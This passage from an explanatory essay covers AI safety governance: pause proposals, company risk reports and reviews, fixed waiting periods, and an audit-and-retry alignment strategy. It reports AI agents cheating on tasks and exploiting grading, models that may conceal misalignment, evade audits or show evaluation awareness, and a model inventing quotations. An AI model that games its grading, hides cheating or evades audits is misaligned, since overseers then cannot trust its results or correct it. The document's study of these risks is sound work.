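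Explaining the problems is also difficult. Dai gave no examples at first, expecting most readers to misunderstand an illegible problem or dismiss it. Dai later listed many, a lot of them philosophical, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), and admitted to some hopelessness about making all of them clear to the people who matter. Dai hopes that future AI advisers might understand them, but those advisers would at least have to be more reliable than the AI of the time. When a participant in the original discussion had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize it, the model invented a comment by Christiano, apologized when corrected, and then made up comments by other well-known researchers.

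It may be more realistic to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. Leaders can leave room for a hidden problem without understanding it. In the illustration, a developer that added even 10 percentage points to every risk estimate for unidentified problems would not have deployed at a visible risk of 5%.

Assessors can help by reporting what they did not cover. At the start of the illustration, the visible problems make up 15 of the 35 points of risk, or 43%. After the research, they make up 5 of 25, or 20%. An assessment that covers only visible problems therefore leaves out a growing share of the risk as its headline figure improves. Assessors could list next to that figure the failures they looked for, the ones they could not test for, and their best guess at the risk from everything else.

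Assessors could base that guess on last year's assessment by counting how many of the serious problems found since then were of a kind it had not mentioned. If half were, it would be rash to assume that this year's list covers much more than half of the problems still to be found. Even this count is too optimistic, because it includes only the surprises that have already come to light. Wen and colleagues, for example, could report only the tricks that somebody had caught their automated researchers using.

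A company that publishes such a list will look more dangerous than a rival that publishes only a low number, even if the first company's system is safer. Few companies are likely to do this voluntarily, so the requirement would have to apply to all of them at once.

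## Standards proposed for declaring alignment solved

Even after an assessor has described the gaps in a safety assessment, someone has to decide when a system is safe enough. People who want to halt AI development have had to specify what would end the halt. Companies that keep developing AI have had to explain why it is acceptable to deploy systems whose alignment nobody has confirmed. Their rules differ most in what should happen if the evidence never shows whether a system is safe enough.

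### What would end a pause

In October 2025 a public Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, and tens of thousands of people signed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that the statement would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

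Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement that could enforce such a ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so companies were already exceeding the proposed limit by then. Inspectors would monitor every collection of AI chips worth more than about $500,000. People could keep using existing AI systems, but the coalition would restrict research that might lead to much more capable ones.

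The campaign group PauseAI has published a proposal that would let developers train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they can guarantee safety. The guarantee would require both proof and a strong scientific consensus that alignment has been solved.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks restraint should apply again at each new level of AI, and doubts that one pause followed by one verdict is the right model. Before every potentially dangerous step, a developer would submit a safety case to a neutral body, much as an aircraft maker has to satisfy an aviation regulator.

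| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence required | If the evidence never settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No particular body | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | The ban stays |
| Scher and colleagues | A council that starts with the United States and China | That developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk | The halt continues, potentially for decades |
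| PauseAI | An international agency | Proof and scientific consensus | The ban stays, permanently if alignment is unsolvable |
| Carlsmith | A neutral third party, at least within one country | A good enough safety case for the next step | The standard may change with the costs of waiting |

### If nobody can meet the standard

Requiring scientific consensus stops one over-optimistic developer from going ahead alone, but scientists who all rely on the same flawed evidence could still wrongly agree that alignment is solved. Public support instead indicates whether people accept the remaining risk.

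A more common objection is that a ban with such conditions would never end. In 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close every reactor. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the one scientists placed on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Many people fear that advanced AI could hide its intentions even under close inspection, and nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't doing this. If the law requires such proof, critics argue, the ban will continue by default. Chips and algorithms may also improve during the ban, so AI would leap ahead as soon as it ended. Each new government would then have more reason to keep the ban.

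Someone who thinks alignment may be unsolvable can accept all this, since a permanent ban would then be the right outcome. The objection is harder to answer for those who want a ban to buy time. Carlsmith supports slowing AI down but warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus, because waiting also has risks. On Carlsmith's rough figures, it is worth waiting another year if doing so lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

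A pause may also fail before anyone meets the standard. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on it, although AIs doing research could speed it up again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding a pause for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

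The strictest standards may therefore produce the outcome their supporters most want to avoid, because if nobody finds a proof while the pause holds, the next developer to go ahead may not have to meet any standard at all. Scher and colleagues propose preventing this by restricting research as well as computing power. Carlsmith replies that checking for secret research worldwide would require frightening levels of surveillance.

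Carlsmith would consider changing the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. This makes sense if the approved developers are more careful than the others. But "safe enough" would then depend partly on what rivals are doing, and a regulator might approve a system that still carried a serious risk.

Finding a judge that every country trusts is also difficult. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's safety case and keep it from competitors. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and the United States would assume that anything it showed them could reach China. If a safety case revealed how to build better AI, it would help secret projects and shorten the halt, so the leading country would have a strong reason to withhold the evidence the judge most needs. A council like the one Scher and colleagues propose would have to solve this problem before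 it could end the halt.

Governments may still be more willing to wait than people expect. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence while its rival waits, a 60% risk if the rival builds it first, and a 10% risk if both go slowly. The country has reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is waiting, racing adds 40 points of risk. Few governments should want that, though leaders who don't believe in the risk would race anyway. Both waiting and racing can therefore be stable, and which one happens depends largely on what each side expects the other to do.

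### What companies require of themselves

Some opponents of a blanket ban would accept a pause that starts only when tests show that an AI system has a dangerous ability. Several companies have adopted voluntary versions of this rule. It is easier to apply than a rule for ending a pause, because a single demonstration can establish that a system has an ability, while ending a pause requires showing that the system is safe, which no number of passed tests can establish.

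Such thresholds sometimes do hold back a company. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after it crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). By December, OpenAI had released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that accelerates AI research and another for AI that automates it. The company listed both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

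To justify deployment, a company also has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this without claiming that alignment is solved. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive very unlikely. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic argues that the expected harm from it is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment is pervasive.

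The case therefore depends heavily on the claim that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to cause trouble, an examination of how it trained the new models, and an alignment assessment of those models. None of these is enough alone, and Anthropic judges from them that such misalignment is "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

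The combined strength of the four kinds of evidence depends on whether they could all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose someone starts at a 50% probability that the model is misaligned, and each kind of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the model is aligned. The probability of misalignment then falls to about 0.4% if the four are independent, but only to 20% if they are all the same evidence in different forms. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If it is, this would weaken the assessment of the new models and probably also the good record of the old ones, since much of that record comes from tests.

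In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned models very low but not fully negligible. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026. The rating rose while measured behaviour was improving, whereas in a deadline model risk should fall as researchers get closer to the finish. Anthropic kept deploying models because it still considered the risk acceptable.

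### Outside reviews of the companies' case

Anthropic makes the decision, but it has let outsiders check parts of its reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the February report's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its models were used, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR criticized the survey for its small sample and its framing.

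On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The case for deploying the model therefore became convincing partly because Anthropic had already deployed it. That was tolerable for a model that turned out to be too weak to cause this kind of catastrophe, but developers can't rely on evidence from after release when a model could cause one.

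The value of such reviews also depends on what reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their text. But reviewers who see only a company's argument can find gaps in it more easily than facts it omits.

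METR had far more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had greatly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential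 RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and concluded that the speed-up appeared to have crossed the threshold of two. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. An outside judge needs to see how a company builds its AI, which is what the company most wants to hide. Carlsmith expects the same conflict between countries.

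### A wait with a fixed length

A company could avoid the dispute over evidence by waiting for a set time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments and evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees.

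Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has promised not to use a new frontier model during that time for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use the model for safety research. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The wait ends on a fixed date, whatever the researchers have found. In the earlier illustration of hidden flaws, where checkers take ten months on average to find a detectable flaw, they would have about a 5% chance of finding it in 14 days, 18% in 60 days and 26% in 90. If the chance of a flaw started at 30%, 60 days without finding one would lower it only to about 26%, even if the checks could eventually find any flaw. A wait this short is mostly useful if AI makes checking much faster, or if the wait gives a company time to act on a problem its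 tests have already revealed.

The wait may not slow AI down much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled its effect on how quickly AI could improve itself. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the offer of 14 days. He had once compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

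Amodei opposes a general pause. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The Statement on Superintelligence instead puts the burden of proof on developers. If the evidence stays ambiguous, its signatories want nobody to build superintelligence, while Amodei wants careful companies to continue.

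Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

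### Carrying on without knowing

Companies that continue developing AI need a way to work without ever learning whether they have solved alignment. In *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay, Samuel Bowman judged it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment well enough before the first AGI systems arrived, and even less likely that they would know if they did. His strategy, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, is to focus on catching and fixing failures.

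The developer trains a model with ordinary methods and audits it at several points during training. The auditors study its internals, try to provoke bad behaviour, and prompt it out of its usual assistant role. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause. The developer then goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. Once the auditors stop finding warning signs, the developer releases the model but keeps monitoring it. If every attempt fails in a similar way, the developer should change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

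Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. Tests on partly trained versions showed the model cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly solved the problem.

Bowman hypothesizes that the process should reach a point without warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that a model that reaches this point should be very likely to be aligned. Passing the audits shows only that the work appears complete, so the strategy depends on how often a model that passes is not aligned.

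Let a be the chance that one attempt produces an aligned model, and d the chance that the audits catch a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass and the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

(1 − a)(1 − d) / (a + (1 − a)(1 − d))

Suppose there are six kinds of audit and each catches 60% of misaligned models. If the audits fail independently, only 0.4% of misaligned models pass all six. When half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass every audit has a 0.4% chance of being misaligned. When only one attempt in twenty does, that chance rises to 7%, because the audits have to catch many more misaligned models before an aligned one is produced. If 5% of misaligned models can instead pass every audit, the two chances become 5% and 49%.

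A developer whose model passes the audits on the second try has more reason for confidence than one whose model passes on the nineteenth, even if the final audits look identical. Bowman also worries that repeated attempts could gradually select for models that evade the audits. A developer with excellent versions of all the proposed checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three of them, a handful of attempts could be too many.

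Bowman proposes testing the audits by having researchers who know all of them deliberately try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If the researchers succeed, the audits need improvement, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Bowman intends the strategy for AI at about the level of human experts. Both parts of the hypothesis become doubtful for much more capable systems, which may be harder to align and may evade audits in ways no person would think of. Bowman hopes that trustworthy AI systems will be doing much of the safety work by then. Wrongly trusting those systems would be especially serious, because they would help judge every later system.

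Bowman openly gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. He defends this by saying that audits are the quickest way to reach whatever confidence is achievable soon. He may well be right, but a developer could follow the strategy perfectly and still not reach a level of confidence that others would accept.

### The dispute over how near a solution is

The bumpers strategy makes most sense if alignment is neither trivial nor extremely hard, and researchers disagree about whether that is so. Garriga-Alonso's confidence rests partly on the way developers train language models. In 2019, when systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Models that learn from huge amounts of human writing seem to pick up an understanding of those values, Garriga-Alonso told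 Transformer. This solves part of the old problem, but a model can understand what its users want and still do something else.

Leike and Hubinger expect the hardest part to begin once AI is smarter than the people overseeing it, so better results on current models can only partly settle the dispute.

Some of the dispute is about how much safety is enough, so two people could agree that the risk of extinction is 5% and still disagree about whether alignment is nearly solved. Even Dalrymple's lower estimate of that risk is 5%. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, thinks companies need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks society accepts from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable.

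In November 2026, Christiano warned an audience in Toronto of a high risk that AI would take over within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

Current models still do this in tests, some far more than others. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

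| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best model hardly ever cheated, and one Google model cheated about an eighth as often as another, so frequent cheating is evidently not inevitable. But a model that cheated in 0.8% of a million similar tasks would still cheat 8,000 times. The figures also include only the cheating that Gray Swan detected, so a low score could partly reflect a model that hides its cheating better.

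The high scores are harder to explain away. What researchers at the best companies have learned about preventing cheating has not been applied to every model that people can use. Researchers such as Garriga-Alonso and Christiano disagree so much that the broad scientific consensus the Statement requires is a long way off. Under Amodei's rule, a company could start using its next model after 60 to 90 days even without that consensus.
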